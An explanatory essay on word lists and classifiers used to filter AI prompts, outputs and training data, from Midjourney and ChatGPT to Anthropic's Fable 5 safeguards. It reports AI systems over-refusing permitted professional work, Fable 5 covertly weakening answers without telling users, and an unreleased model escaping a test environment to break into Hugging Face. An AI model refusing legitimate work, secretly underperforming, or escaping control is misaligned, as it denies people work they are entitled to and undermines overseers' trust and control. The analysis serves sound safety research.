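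On 13 July 2022 the social media platform Weibo announced that it would act against homophones and "misspelled" words (What's on Weibo, *Weibo Vows to Crack Down on Homophones and ‘Misspelled’ Words*). In October 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China and the education ministry announced a national campaign against distortions of a word's sound, form or meaning, invented slang, and the misuse of obscure expressions (notice reproduced in Language Log, *PRC cyberspace authorities fight against bad memes and distorted pronunciation*). Experts told Radio Free Asia that the aim was to curb young people's slang and abbreviations (*China launches crackdown on ‘unauthorized’ use of language*, 2024). According to China Digital Times, many users who commented on the announcement blamed the censors and the large platforms.

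There are no published figures on what either campaign achieved. After the first, Language Log's *Typos as a means for circumventing censorship* carried a report that evasive language was still developing despite attempts to suppress it. In 2024 the authorities evidently thought there was still a lot to remove.

Matching words by sound has the same drawback as allowing more changes to "cherries", since it also catches people who mean a different word that sounds similar. Michigan Public (2024) carried a commentary about a blogger in China who asked how to clean a flask. In Chinese, the phrase sounds like the name of the country's leader, Xi Jinping, and censors took the question down because they suspected it was about how to get rid of him. The blogger may have been joking, but someone who really wanted to clean a flask could have used the same words.

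## Word lists inside AI systems

A chatbot may refuse to discuss a subject because it has learned to refuse, or because a learned classifier screens requests, as with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so a refusal doesn't prove that a word list is in use. Better evidence would be an error message that names the banned word, a copy of the list, or a block that occurs whatever the rest of the text says. Evidence of this kind shows that companies and researchers have used word lists on prompts, answers and training data. A Chinese national standard also calls for them.

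### Prompts

Midjourney, a service that generates images from written descriptions, banned individual words. In February 2023, MIT Technology Review found that these included "placenta", "cervix", "fallopian tubes" and "sperm". PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans Words About the Reproductive System to Fight AI Porn* (2023) describes the ban as a temporary measure against shocking or gory images. Midjourney also temporarily locked out some users who tried one of the words. According to an excerpt from the original article posted by the forum user marketrent, the service accepted "liver" and "kidney". A picture of a liver can be as gory as one of a placenta, so the list was probably meant mainly to block sexual images.

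Julia Rockwell, a clinical data analyst, found that Midjourney had banned the word "placenta" when she asked for a fun picture of one for a friend, a cell biologist who studies the organ. The Intercept (2023) reports that Rockwell then looked for other banned words and sent her findings to MIT Technology Review. In April 2023, Midjourney answered another request with the message "The word 'abortion' is banned" and warned that it might revoke access for users who got around the filter. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator at the time, rejected "abortion pills" with a vaguer message about its content policy. That rejection could have come from a word list or a classifier.

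Midjourney still blocks some prompts automatically, according to its *Community Guidelines*. Its moderation notes do not say whether this blocking uses a word list, and they warn that a prompt may break the rules even if it is not blocked.

Microsoft began blocking phrases in its Copilot image generator in March 2024, after one of its engineers, Shane Jones, complained about the tool to the US Federal Trade Commission. The generator had drawn demons and monsters alongside terms related to abortion rights, as well as teenagers with assault rifles. The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator after employee goes to FTC* (2024) reports that Microsoft blocked "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", a slang term for cannabis. Stuff (2024) tried these prompts and got a message that something might have triggered Microsoft's guidelines on responsible AI. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft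 Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images* reports that Microsoft also blocked the misspelling "pro choce".

According to GZERO Media, Microsoft told CNBC that it was "putting additional controls in place", but this statement doesn't identify the kind of filter it had added. The filter was most likely a word list. The two slogans come from opposite sides of the abortion debate and neither is violent, so a classifier for violent requests would probably not have rejected them.

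This filter addressed a fault in the model more than misuse. When users typed "pro choice", the model drew demons they hadn't asked for. Blocking the phrase stopped the pictures that had embarrassed Microsoft, but the generator still produced violent car crash scenes, according to The Decoder. Microsoft also added a warning that it would suspend people after repeated violations, so users risked suspension for a fault in the model. These reports all date from around the time of the change and do not show whether Microsoft still blocks the phrases.

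### Answers

In 2021 Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of New York University discovered that GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, came with a hidden list of 1,170 words. According to NYU's *Banned*, Copilot would not respond to input containing these words or suggest them. Many were offensive, but the list also included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". A programmer writing a menu of countries would need at least one of these words.

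GitHub had stored the words as hashes, codes calculated from each word that can't be directly reversed. This hides a list from casual readers, but anyone who guesses a word can calculate its hash and look for a match.

Users later complained on GitHub's forum that Copilot also stopped working on code about gender. In *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, a developer in the fashion industry objected that age and gender are essential categories there and "entirely apolitical". The developer blamed banned words, which is plausible given the earlier discovery. But a different filter could have caused the same behaviour, so the complaint doesn't prove that GitHub kept the 2021 list.

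The evidence is stronger for ChatGPT. In late 2024, users found that it would not write the name "David Mayer". 404 Media reports that typing the name anywhere in a prompt, even in the middle of a conversation, produced an error and ended the chat. Five other names had the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. An article reproduced in the AI Incident Database attributes the errors to a hard-coded filter that checks the model's output before the user receives it. Willison (2024) pointed out on 3 December that the names caused no errors when developers used OpenAI's models through its programming interface. This suggests that the filter was part of the ChatGPT app and not something the model had learned.

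At least two of the names belonged to people whom ChatGPT had falsely accused. It had claimed that Hood, an Australian mayor, went to prison for bribery, when he had been the whistleblower. Hood threatened to sue in 2023, and OpenAI eventually filtered his name, according to TechSpot. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment scandal involving Turley, a law professor. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* argues that OpenAI blocked the names to avoid nuisance legal threats.

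A word list is better suited to this purpose than to catching malicious users. OpenAI couldn't reliably stop the model from inventing facts about Hood, but it could stop the model from naming him. However, the filter also blocked every true statement that used his name, and it couldn't distinguish between people who share a name. Nobody outside the company knew which David Mayer the filter was for. A teacher with a pupil called David Faber could have lost a whole conversation by asking ChatGPT to sort a class register.

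OpenAI had unblocked "David Mayer" by the time TechSpot reported on the names, but the other five still caused errors. None of these reports shows whether OpenAI has since unblocked them.

### Training data

The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, is a collection of English web pages used to train language models such as T5. Its makers started with a snapshot of the web from April 2019 and deleted every page that contained any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. That task is much less demanding, because leaving out a suggestion does little harm to a search engine, whereas a single listed word removed a whole page from C4.

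*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the word list. The list had reduced C4 from 395 million pages to 365 million, a loss of about 8%. But it had removed 21% of the text, because the deleted pages were on average more than three times as long as the ones that remained. We should expect this when a single listed word is enough to delete a page, since a long medical article has more chances to contain one than a short advertisement.

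The researchers grouped 100,000 of the deleted pages by topic. Only 31% fell into largely sexual groups, while other groups concerned science, medicine, law and politics. The remaining 69% weren't all false positives, because the list was also meant to remove hateful and obscene text. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be deleted. The researchers read a sample of 50 deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Most of the sampled pages were therefore the kind the list was meant to remove, but the rest included ordinary writing about same-sex marriage and dating.

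Dodge and colleagues also used a statistical model to assign each page to a dialect:

| Dialect | Pages removed by the list | Share of C4 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

The list removed pages in African American English at nearly seven times the rate for White-aligned English. Some of this gap may come from the method, because the model used to identify dialects had learned them from tweets. If a listed word is common in tweets in one dialect, the model would be more likely to assign that dialect to a web page containing the word.

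The word list also didn't cause most of C4's severe shortage of African American English, though it made the shortage worse. If the list removed 42% of the pages in that dialect and the remaining ones made up 0.07% of the collection, they made up only about 0.11% beforehand. Most of the shortage must therefore have come from what is on the web, from C4's other filters, or from the dialect model's failure to recognise the dialect in longer texts.

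Dodge and colleagues expect models trained on such data to perform poorly on text by and about minorities, though they did not test this by training models with and without the list. They advise against using word lists to filter web text, partly because lists also miss hateful and lewd pages that contain no listed word. C4 is a fixed collection, so its standard version still has these gaps, but they have also published a version made without the word list filter.

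A word list used to filter training data doesn't have to keep up with evasion. No one will see a block and reword a web page from 2015 to get past a filter applied in 2019, so developers don't have to keep adding entries to catch evasions, as platforms do. The filter will still miss pages that happen to use other words, and its list will need new entries when developers collect newer text, but the main problem is false positives.

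### Filtering out dangerous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used a word list to keep language models from learning dual-use biology, which is useful for medicine but could also help someone make a weapon. They focused on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Users can easily remove a prompt filter from such a model, but adding knowledge it never learned is harder.

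To write the list, the researchers had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on subjects of concern and check whether each term was relevant to biological risk by itself. At least 40% of a term's occurrences in their collection of biology papers also had to come from papers of concern. This left 6,178 terms. The filter flagged a document only if it contained at least two of them, whereas one match had been enough for C4. A learned classifier could then examine the flagged documents and return some of them to the training data.

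The list had 98% recall on labeled documents. Its precision was 58% on a test set of scientific papers and 44% on one that also included web pages. In the second set, 36% of the documents were about the subjects of concern, far more than in ordinary web text, so precision in real use must be lower.

The list alone flagged 8.42% of the documents for the main stage of training. When the researchers also required a classifier score above 0.5, only 0.94% remained. If the classifier judged the flagged documents correctly, only about one in nine were about the subjects of concern.

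The researchers then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on text filtered with a much lower classifier threshold, 0.0105, to miss less. The biology scores below are averages over two sets of questions, on which guessing would score about 25%.

| Filter used throughout training | Documents removed in the final stage | Dual-use biology | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 39.7% | 56.1% |
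| Word list alone | 9.36% | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| Word list, then classifier | 4.96% | 30.5% | 57.4% |

The word list alone did as well on biology as the list and classifier together, but it removed nearly twice as many documents from the final stage. The differences in general knowledge are small and may be partly due to chance, since removing documents is unlikely to make a model more knowledgeable.

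The effect of filtering also lasted. After 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text that had been filtered out, the filtered models still scored lower than unfiltered ones on factual questions. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after training a model on the material, usually failed within several hundred steps. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, and the questions did not test the ability to carry out an attack.

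Many of the filter's mistakes are obvious. Even with the classifier, it removed an encyclopedia article about a college basketball tournament that the COVID-19 pandemic had cut short, a news report about oil prices, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their filters probably have high false-positive rates.

Such mistakes did little damage because the web has plenty of other writing about basketball and oil. C4's filter was more harmful because it removed text in dialects that were already scarce. An average score on general-knowledge questions would barely change after such a loss, so the good scores in the table don't rule out harm to some subjects or groups of speakers.

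The *Deep Ignorance* models are public, so other researchers can study how the filtering affected them. Some leading AI companies have also said they filter harmful material from their training data. O'Brien and colleagues note that none has explained precisely what it removes or how, so we don't know how much of this filtering depends on word lists.

### China's keyword libraries

China has written word lists into its rules for chatbots. A February 2024 technical document, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had a section on keyword libraries. The current standard is the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. Companies that run several of the country's best-known chatbots, including Baidu, Alibaba's cloud business and DeepSeek, helped draft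 it.

The standard requires providers to use "keywords, classification models, and other means" to check what users type. For models that run on a user's device, it requires keyword libraries or similar technology to check the output, with regular updates whenever the device is online. It also lists keywords among the methods for filtering training data.

According to an appendix marked "for reference", a keyword library should have at least 10,000 entries, and the provider should update it at least once a week. It should cover 17 risks, with at least 200 keywords for each of eight, which include subversion, separatism and pornography, and at least 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums add up to 2,500, so providers can choose how to distribute the other 7,500.

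The consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions describes the standard as recommended, not mandatory. The standard may still matter in practice because, according to its introduction, it supports the process providers use to register their services with the authorities.

It also limits mistakes. A model should refuse at least 95% of the test questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. Assessors sample at least 300 questions from each group. The second group must include questions about China's political system, ethnic groups and history, where a crude filter would probably block too much. But the test covers only the model's own refusals, so a provider whose model passed could apparently still put a keyword filter in front of it that blocks far more.

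A provider must also set a rule for suspending service to people who repeatedly enter illegal or "unhealthy" information. If the rule counts keyword matches, the provider will suspend some people whose work or studies involve listed words.

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues tested Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen in March 2025, before the standard took effect (*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, 2026). They wrote 80 potentially sensitive queries with the help of three experts on Chinese censorship, and sent each to every service five times in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. Some services rejected the query itself. Others began to answer and then replaced the text with an error message, or stopped after searching the web.

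According to a summary on Lantern, a site that catalogues research findings on censorship, all the services except Baidu-Chat blocked the same Chinese queries in all five runs. They blocked answers much less consistently. Of 349 queries whose answers a service blocked at least once, only 29 had them blocked every time. This is probably because the model words its answer differently on each run, so a listed word may not appear. Baidu-Chat hardly ever blocked a query before processing it, and 79% of its blocks were on answers.

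Lantern reports that every blocked query contained a combination of keywords that triggered the filter when sent by itself. This is stronger evidence of word matching than consistent results are, because a classifier also gives the same score to the same text. The study doesn't show how often these filters block harmless questions, because the researchers chose queries they expected to be sensitive.

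The keyword filters also do not account for most of the censorship. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an audit of DeepSeek in which only 12 of 646 politically sensitive topics produced an error or an empty reply. The researchers found substantial suppression in the other answers by comparing them with the model's reasoning, which sometimes contained information that the answer left out. Unlike an error, a fluent answer with an omission does not alert the user that something is missing.

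### Lists that customers write

Microsoft also lets companies that build on its cloud services write their own word lists. Microsoft's *Use a blocklist in Azure OpenAI* states that each entry can be up to 1,000 characters long and either an exact match or a regular expression. Customers can apply a list to users' prompts, the model's answers, or both, according to Microsoft's instructions for Azure AI Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. Microsoft also documents a word-list feature for Content Safety, a separate service that checks text from any source.

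Other vendors match words differently. Stream, which sells moderation tools, matches whole words and ignores capitalization and adjacent punctuation. Customers can also turn on detection of plurals and of spellings that replace letters with similar characters.

Microsoft tells developers in its *Azure AI Content Safety client library for Python* that its standard classifiers are sufficient for most content safety needs, and suggests adding word lists for terms specific to a customer's use. For example, a company might list the code name of an unreleased product because no general classifier would have learned to detect it.

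## Classifiers that react to words rather than requests

A learned classifier can use the rest of a sentence to tell a gardener's hoe from an insult, which a word list can't do, so replacing lists with classifiers should remove many false positives. But a classifier depends on its training examples, and some classifiers learn to react to single words much as a list would. These learned reactions have no list entry that someone could look up and delete.

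### How a classifier picks up a trigger word

Suppose a company trains a classifier on 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones, and the word "poison" appears in 300 of the harmful requests and ten of the harmless ones. Naive Bayes, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, gives each word a fixed weight:

weight = ln(share of harmful examples with the word / share of harmless examples with the word)

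The weight for "poison" is ln(0.30 / 0.01), or about 3.4. The classifier adds up the weights of the words in a request, so the word multiplies the estimated odds of harm by 30, regardless of the other words.

A classifier built from a language model can take context into account, but it may not learn to. Suppose its training data includes 310 requests that contain the word "poison", and 300 of them are harmful. Flagging every request with that word gives the right label 97% of the time, and only ten examples show what a harmless use looks like. In real use, most people who type the word will be worried dog owners, gardeners and crime novelists. If one in 1,000 requests containing the word is harmful, flagging them all will be wrong 99.9% of the time.

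Developers can correct this by adding harmless requests that contain the word until it no longer predicts the label. To find out which words need this treatment, they can change the word and keep the request, or keep the word and change the request:

| | With "poison" | Without "poison" |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | My dog ate rat poison. What should I do? | My dog ate something toxic. What should I do? |
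| Harmful | How do I poison my neighbour's dog? | How do I make my neighbour's dog seriously ill? |

A classifier that judges the request gives the same result when only the wording changes, while one that relies on a particular word gives the same result for any request containing it. The *Hatevolution* experiment with "doomscrolling" compared results for different wordings with the same meaning.

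Chess discussions are a natural test of whether a classifier reacts to words rather than meaning, because players talk harmlessly about white and black attacking and killing each other's pieces. In 2020 YouTube banned the chess commentator Antonio Radić but quickly reversed the decision, and Radić guessed that the phrase "black against white" had caused the ban. In *Are Chess Discussions Racist?*, Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh (2020) collected 681,995 comments on 8,818 videos from five popular chess channels. They assembled 1,000 comments that existing hate-speech classifiers had flagged but human annotators had confirmed were not hate speech.

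The researchers' results show that a classifier can make mistakes a word list would avoid. "Black", "white" and "attack" are too common for anyone to put on a list of slurs, but a classifier can learn to treat them as signs of hatred when they appear together. The results don't show why YouTube banned Radić. The researchers were collecting mistakes, so we also can't divide 1,000 by 681,995 to get a false-positive rate.

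Trigger words don't explain every such mistake. Davidson and colleagues found that some classifiers treated tweets in two dialects differently even when the tweets contained the same word.

### Over-refusal tests

Language models can also learn to refuse harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, which is called over-refusal. A typical example is refusing to explain how to "kill" a Python process, which means to stop a computer program.

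XSTest, the first test devoted to over-refusal, has 250 handwritten, harmless prompts that sound dangerous. OR-Bench later expanded the idea to 80,000 prompts and tested 32 models. Models with stronger safety training also tended to refuse more harmless prompts.

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent prompts from ten public test sets to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026, and reports that the models now rarely fail the classic over-refusal tests. Developers have had years to train on such prompts, so the models might not do as well on unfamiliar ones. On a harder selection from OR-Bench, most of the refusals by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came from a separate classifier, so improving the model can't correct them.

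Newer tests use requests from professional work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. All the prompts were legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. They refused 30.5% of prompts containing attack vocabulary such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the others.

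The comparison is weaker evidence for trigger words than it looks, because the two groups of prompts also asked for different things. Somebody who writes "payload" is more likely to be analysing malware, where the models refused 34.3% of requests, than reading system logs, where they refused none. The percentages also imply that only about 120 prompts contained the attack vocabulary, so roughly seven in eight refusals were of prompts with none of these words.

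Campbell and colleagues then tried to predict the refusals. They measured success by the chance that a refused prompt would get a higher score than an answered one, so guessing would give 0.5. Attack vocabulary and claims of authorisation together reached only 0.572, while a numerical representation of the whole prompt's meaning reached 0.827. They conclude that the models reacted more to similarity in meaning than to keywords. That is probably true of most refusals, but the low score doesn't show that the vocabulary had no effect. Words that appear in 5% of prompts can't predict most refusals, however much they matter when they do appear.

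The researchers' best evidence about wording comes from prompts in which students claimed to be authorised, for example by mentioning the defending team. The models refused 21.8% of these prompts, but only 13.7% when the researchers removed the claim and kept the task. The models were therefore reacting to how the students described themselves. Malicious users make the same claim, and the models had no way to check it.

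These figures are all approximate because the researchers counted vague advice as a refusal and detected refusals by searching the replies for standard phrases, which is in effect a keyword filter.

### The same biology prompts, 19 models

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three prompts about designing proteins. Within each set, the task stays the same but its subject changes. In one set, each prompt asks for a protein that binds to a different target: a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or a bacterial toxin. Across 19 models tested in May 2026, the refusal rate ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

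Since every model received the same prompts, most of this variation must come from developers' choices about what to block. The test can't isolate the effect of trigger words, because changing the target changes the request as well as the wording. Weidener and colleagues used Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-positive rate, to measure how well each model separates the harmless subjects from the riskier ones. A model that refuses either everything or nothing scores 0.

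xAI's Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, so it must have refused at least 79% of the riskier prompts and at most 21% of the harmless ones. Yet it ranked seventh for refusals overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than Anthropic's earlier models without getting any better at detecting dual-use requests, which suggests that it was refusing more harmless prompts. A high score doesn't necessarily mean good judgement, because models get credit for refusing to design a protein that binds to a toxin, and such a protein might be an antidote.

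Anthropic's safeguards also seem to work differently from other developers'. Weidener and colleagues repeated some prompts with four different sets of background instructions. The refusal rates of two Claude models varied by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of models from Mistral, DeepSeek and Amazon varied by 26.7 to 86.7 points. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals also gave the same reason. We would expect both results if a separate filter blocked the prompts before the Claude models could respond, while the refusals from the other models came from the models themselves and depended more on the background instructions.

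### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It was the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of partners could use, but with learned classifiers that looked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing one. When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. This use of a less capable model instead of a refusal is called a fallback. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

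Anthropic meant the classifiers to cover far more than dangerous requests. It said at launch that most biology and chemistry requests would fall back, and later wrote that it had intentionally blocked almost all biology queries. It also warned that the safeguards could flag safe, normal content, according to *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026).

According to the launch post, the safeguards triggered, on average, in less than 5% of sessions. The post gives no figure for individual requests. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports a much smaller figure, 0.03% of traffic, but it covers only requests about developing advanced AI. Fable 5 at first gave deliberately weakened answers to those requests without telling the user. Anthropic apologised within two days of the launch and said it would make these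 safeguards visible too.

The difference between sessions and requests matters most for long automated jobs, as Heloir Yan, in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, points out. Suppose an ordinary session has ten requests and a 5% chance of at least one fallback. If requests triggered the classifiers independently, a job with 200 requests would have a chance of

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

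Fallbacks would be concentrated among people who work on the blocked subjects. If 4% of sessions concerned biology and all of them fell back, the average could still be below 5%, but biologists would hardly get to use Fable 5. The figure also includes requests that Anthropic was right to block, so it isn't a false-positive rate.

Complaints began at once. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, wrote that Fable 5 flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk (The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*). Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, said it rejected anything "tangentially cyber related", including a request to read a blog post (Franceschi-Bicchierai's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable*). *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous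 prompts* (Claburn, 2026) collected other examples. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

### Why Anthropic blocked so much

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) argues that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities they could not find anywhere else. Anthropic says that sophisticated attackers can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, and that some legitimate research requires the same steps. For example, scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic estimated that waiting to build a narrower classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including the many users who never ask about biology.

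This is a reasonable argument for a temporary restriction, particularly because a fallback is less disruptive to the user than an outright refusal. Someone who asks what a blood test result means will often get a good answer from Opus. A scientist who needs Fable 5 because the older model isn't capable enough loses much more, and the argument gets weaker the longer the restriction lasts. Anthropic could also give vetted scientists access to Fable 5 while it improved the classifier, and said at launch that it planned to.

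Anthropic took the same approach to cybersecurity. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but that the classifier blocks anyway. The margin makes the classifier less likely to miss a harmful request. It also means that someone who gets slightly past the boundary will usually reach only harmless material. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

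### Was it the word or the topic?

Unutmaz's complaint suggests that "cancer" had become a trigger word, but the classifier may have reacted to the subject instead, since Anthropic had set it to catch nearly all of biology. If so, a question about malignant tumours that never used the word "cancer" should also have fallen back.

One blocked prompt can't show whether the classifier reacted to the word "cancer" or to the topic, but a pair of prompts could. If Fable 5 had fallen back when someone born under the star sign Cancer asked for a horoscope, the word would be the likely cause. If it had answered the horoscope question but fallen back on the one about tumours, the likely cause would be the topic.

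Neither explanation fits a block on "hello". Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memories of earlier conversations. A stored note about an experiment could therefore have triggered the classifier when a biologist typed only a greeting. This would also explain Palmiotti's blog post, if the post was about security.

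The wide topic boundary probably explains most of the biology fallbacks, because Anthropic announced it at launch, before anyone had complained. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, the rules that separate allowed requests from blocked ones, and described harmless uses in detail. It then produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. The retraining narrowed the topic and also added harmless examples that contain "cancer", which is how developers correct a trigger word. Either change would reduce fallbacks, so the drop is weaker evidence for the topic boundary explanation than it seems.

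Overreaction to a trigger word needs a different fix from a topic boundary that is drawn too broadly. Developers can correct the reaction to a word without letting through anything they meant to block. To narrow a topic boundary, they have to decide that some requests they meant to block are safe enough to allow, and they can't settle that by improving the training data.

A classifier can also examine a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a request, instead of the text itself. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes this approach in Opus 5's handling of cybersecurity, where a small program called a probe reads the activations and passes anything suspicious to a second model for a closer check. A probe may be able to distinguish two meanings of a word if the model represents them differently. But if Anthropic trained it to flag a whole subject, it would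 still flag harmless questions about that subject.

### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

Anthropic changed the safeguards several times in the five months after the launch:

| 2026 | Change | Effect reported by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July | Stricter cybersecurity classifier | More false positives in routine coding and debugging |
| August | New biology rules and retrained classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
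| Fable 5.1 | More precise cybersecurity classifier, and finding vulnerabilities allowed | About 60% fewer interventions per coding session |
| 9 November (Fable 5.2) | Biology and cybersecurity safeguards kept, verified access expanded | |

The July change followed a dispute with the US government. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, and on 12 June the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw the model from all users. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, but it still trained the stricter classifier. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

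When Anthropic improved the classifier in August, it said that all biology-related fallbacks had fallen by about 85%. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that the safeguards fire 85% less often for harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. The first figure also counts research requests that Anthropic still means to block. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, quotes one observer's joke that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Anthropic expected the change to give healthcare professionals more help with clinical tasks, so the original classifier had evidently been blocking some of their work.

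The 60% figure for Fable 5.1 is harder to interpret. Anthropic calls it a reduction in false positives, but in the same announcement it also says that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of the drop comes from the decision to let people use the model to find vulnerabilities. Blocking those requests was correct under the old rules, so interventions can fall without the classifier becoming more accurate. The comparison is also with Fable 5's previous safeguards, which Anthropic had made stricter in July, so some of the improvement may have only undone that change.

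Much research still falls back under rules that Anthropic chose deliberately, including virology, toxicology and drug design in biology, and writing exploits and testing systems by trying to break into them in cybersecurity. As with Meta's "shaheed" rule, a virologist's harmless question that the rule covers probably wouldn't be counted as a false positive. The virologist may also be charged for it, because Anthropic charges for biology requests that it blocks before the model has answered. It does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and says that biology is among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same stage.

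Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable still has strong safeguards in both subjects. Fable and Mythos are the same model, so the difference in their scores is one measure of how much the safeguards reduce performance. On a test of automated scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes this small gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. The safeguards could lower Fable's score much more in a specialised field such as protein design, where Anthropic gives a score only for Mythos 5.2.

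### What blocked professionals lose

A person whose request falls back can rephrase it or use another tool, but an automated system may stop. Weidener and colleagues describe research systems where a language model runs a series of programs to design a protein, and a refusal at any step ends the job. They cite a test of such systems in which three of six leading models refused every task.

Security workers are especially worried about delays during an attack. In August 2026, *The safety penalty*, from Cisco's threat research group Talos, used its title as a name for what defenders lose when safeguards block their legitimate work. For example, a model may refuse to unscramble malware or explain how an attack works. The analyst then has to do the job by hand while the attack continues.

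Cisco Talos's main example is an incident that began in July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked its usual cloud-based model to help investigate, but the model refused. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, but lost time. Cisco Talos doesn't say how long the delay was or whether a classifier caused the refusal. It also doesn't name the model that refused, so the example isn't evidence about Fable 5.

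Cisco Talos argues that attackers face no such penalty, since they can choose models that don't refuse. Whether this makes the safeguards pointless depends on how good those other models are. Cisco Talos thinks that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning, while Anthropic says that Mythos-class models give attackers serious help they could not get elsewhere. Both may be right about different tasks. Anthropic's tests in June showed that several weaker models could find the vulnerabilities Fable 5 had found. This supports Cisco Talos on routine work, and Anthropic later stopped blocking the search for vulnerabilities. But those tests provide little evidence about the most difficult attacks, which are Anthropic's main reason for keeping the safeguards.

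Cisco Talos advises organisations to measure how often their models refuse and to keep a second model under their own control. This would work for a large company with its own specialists, but a small hospital or town council, which has the same need during an attack, probably can't run a model itself.

### Verified access

Anthropic now exempts approved professionals from some of its classifiers' restrictions. The Cyber Verification Program gives approved security teams fewer restrictions on Claude Mythos 5.2 and several other models. The Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, does the same for biology. When Anthropic announced Fable 5.1, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had expanded both programmes by the launch of Fable 5.2, though it still vets applicants. Mythos users must normally also let Anthropic keep their data for 30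 days for safety monitoring.

A student and an attacker may send exactly the same question about a piece of malware, so even a better classifier can't separate them by analysing the text. Saying "I am authorised" doesn't help much, since anyone can type it, and in Campbell and colleagues' study it made refusals more common. A verification programme adds evidence from outside the prompt by checking the person's employer and work.

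But it helps only people who can apply and are approved. A biology student working alone may have no organisation to vouch for them, and a patient who wants to understand a paper about the virus that made them ill isn't a life scientist. Both still depend on where Anthropic draws the boundary.

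## What carries over from platforms to AI systems, and what does not

The platforms' record suggests an argument against putting keyword filters in front of AI systems:

1. A filter matches words in a prompt exactly as it matches words in a post, so it will flag the same kinds of harmless text.
2. Misuse is at least as rare among prompts as rule-breaking is among posts, so the filter's precision will be at least as low.
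3. People whose wording gets blocked will change it, so the filter will miss more and more.
4. New wordings spread from user to user, so the misses won't be confined to a few ingenious people.
5. Misses and wrong blocks do about as much harm on an AI system as on a platform.
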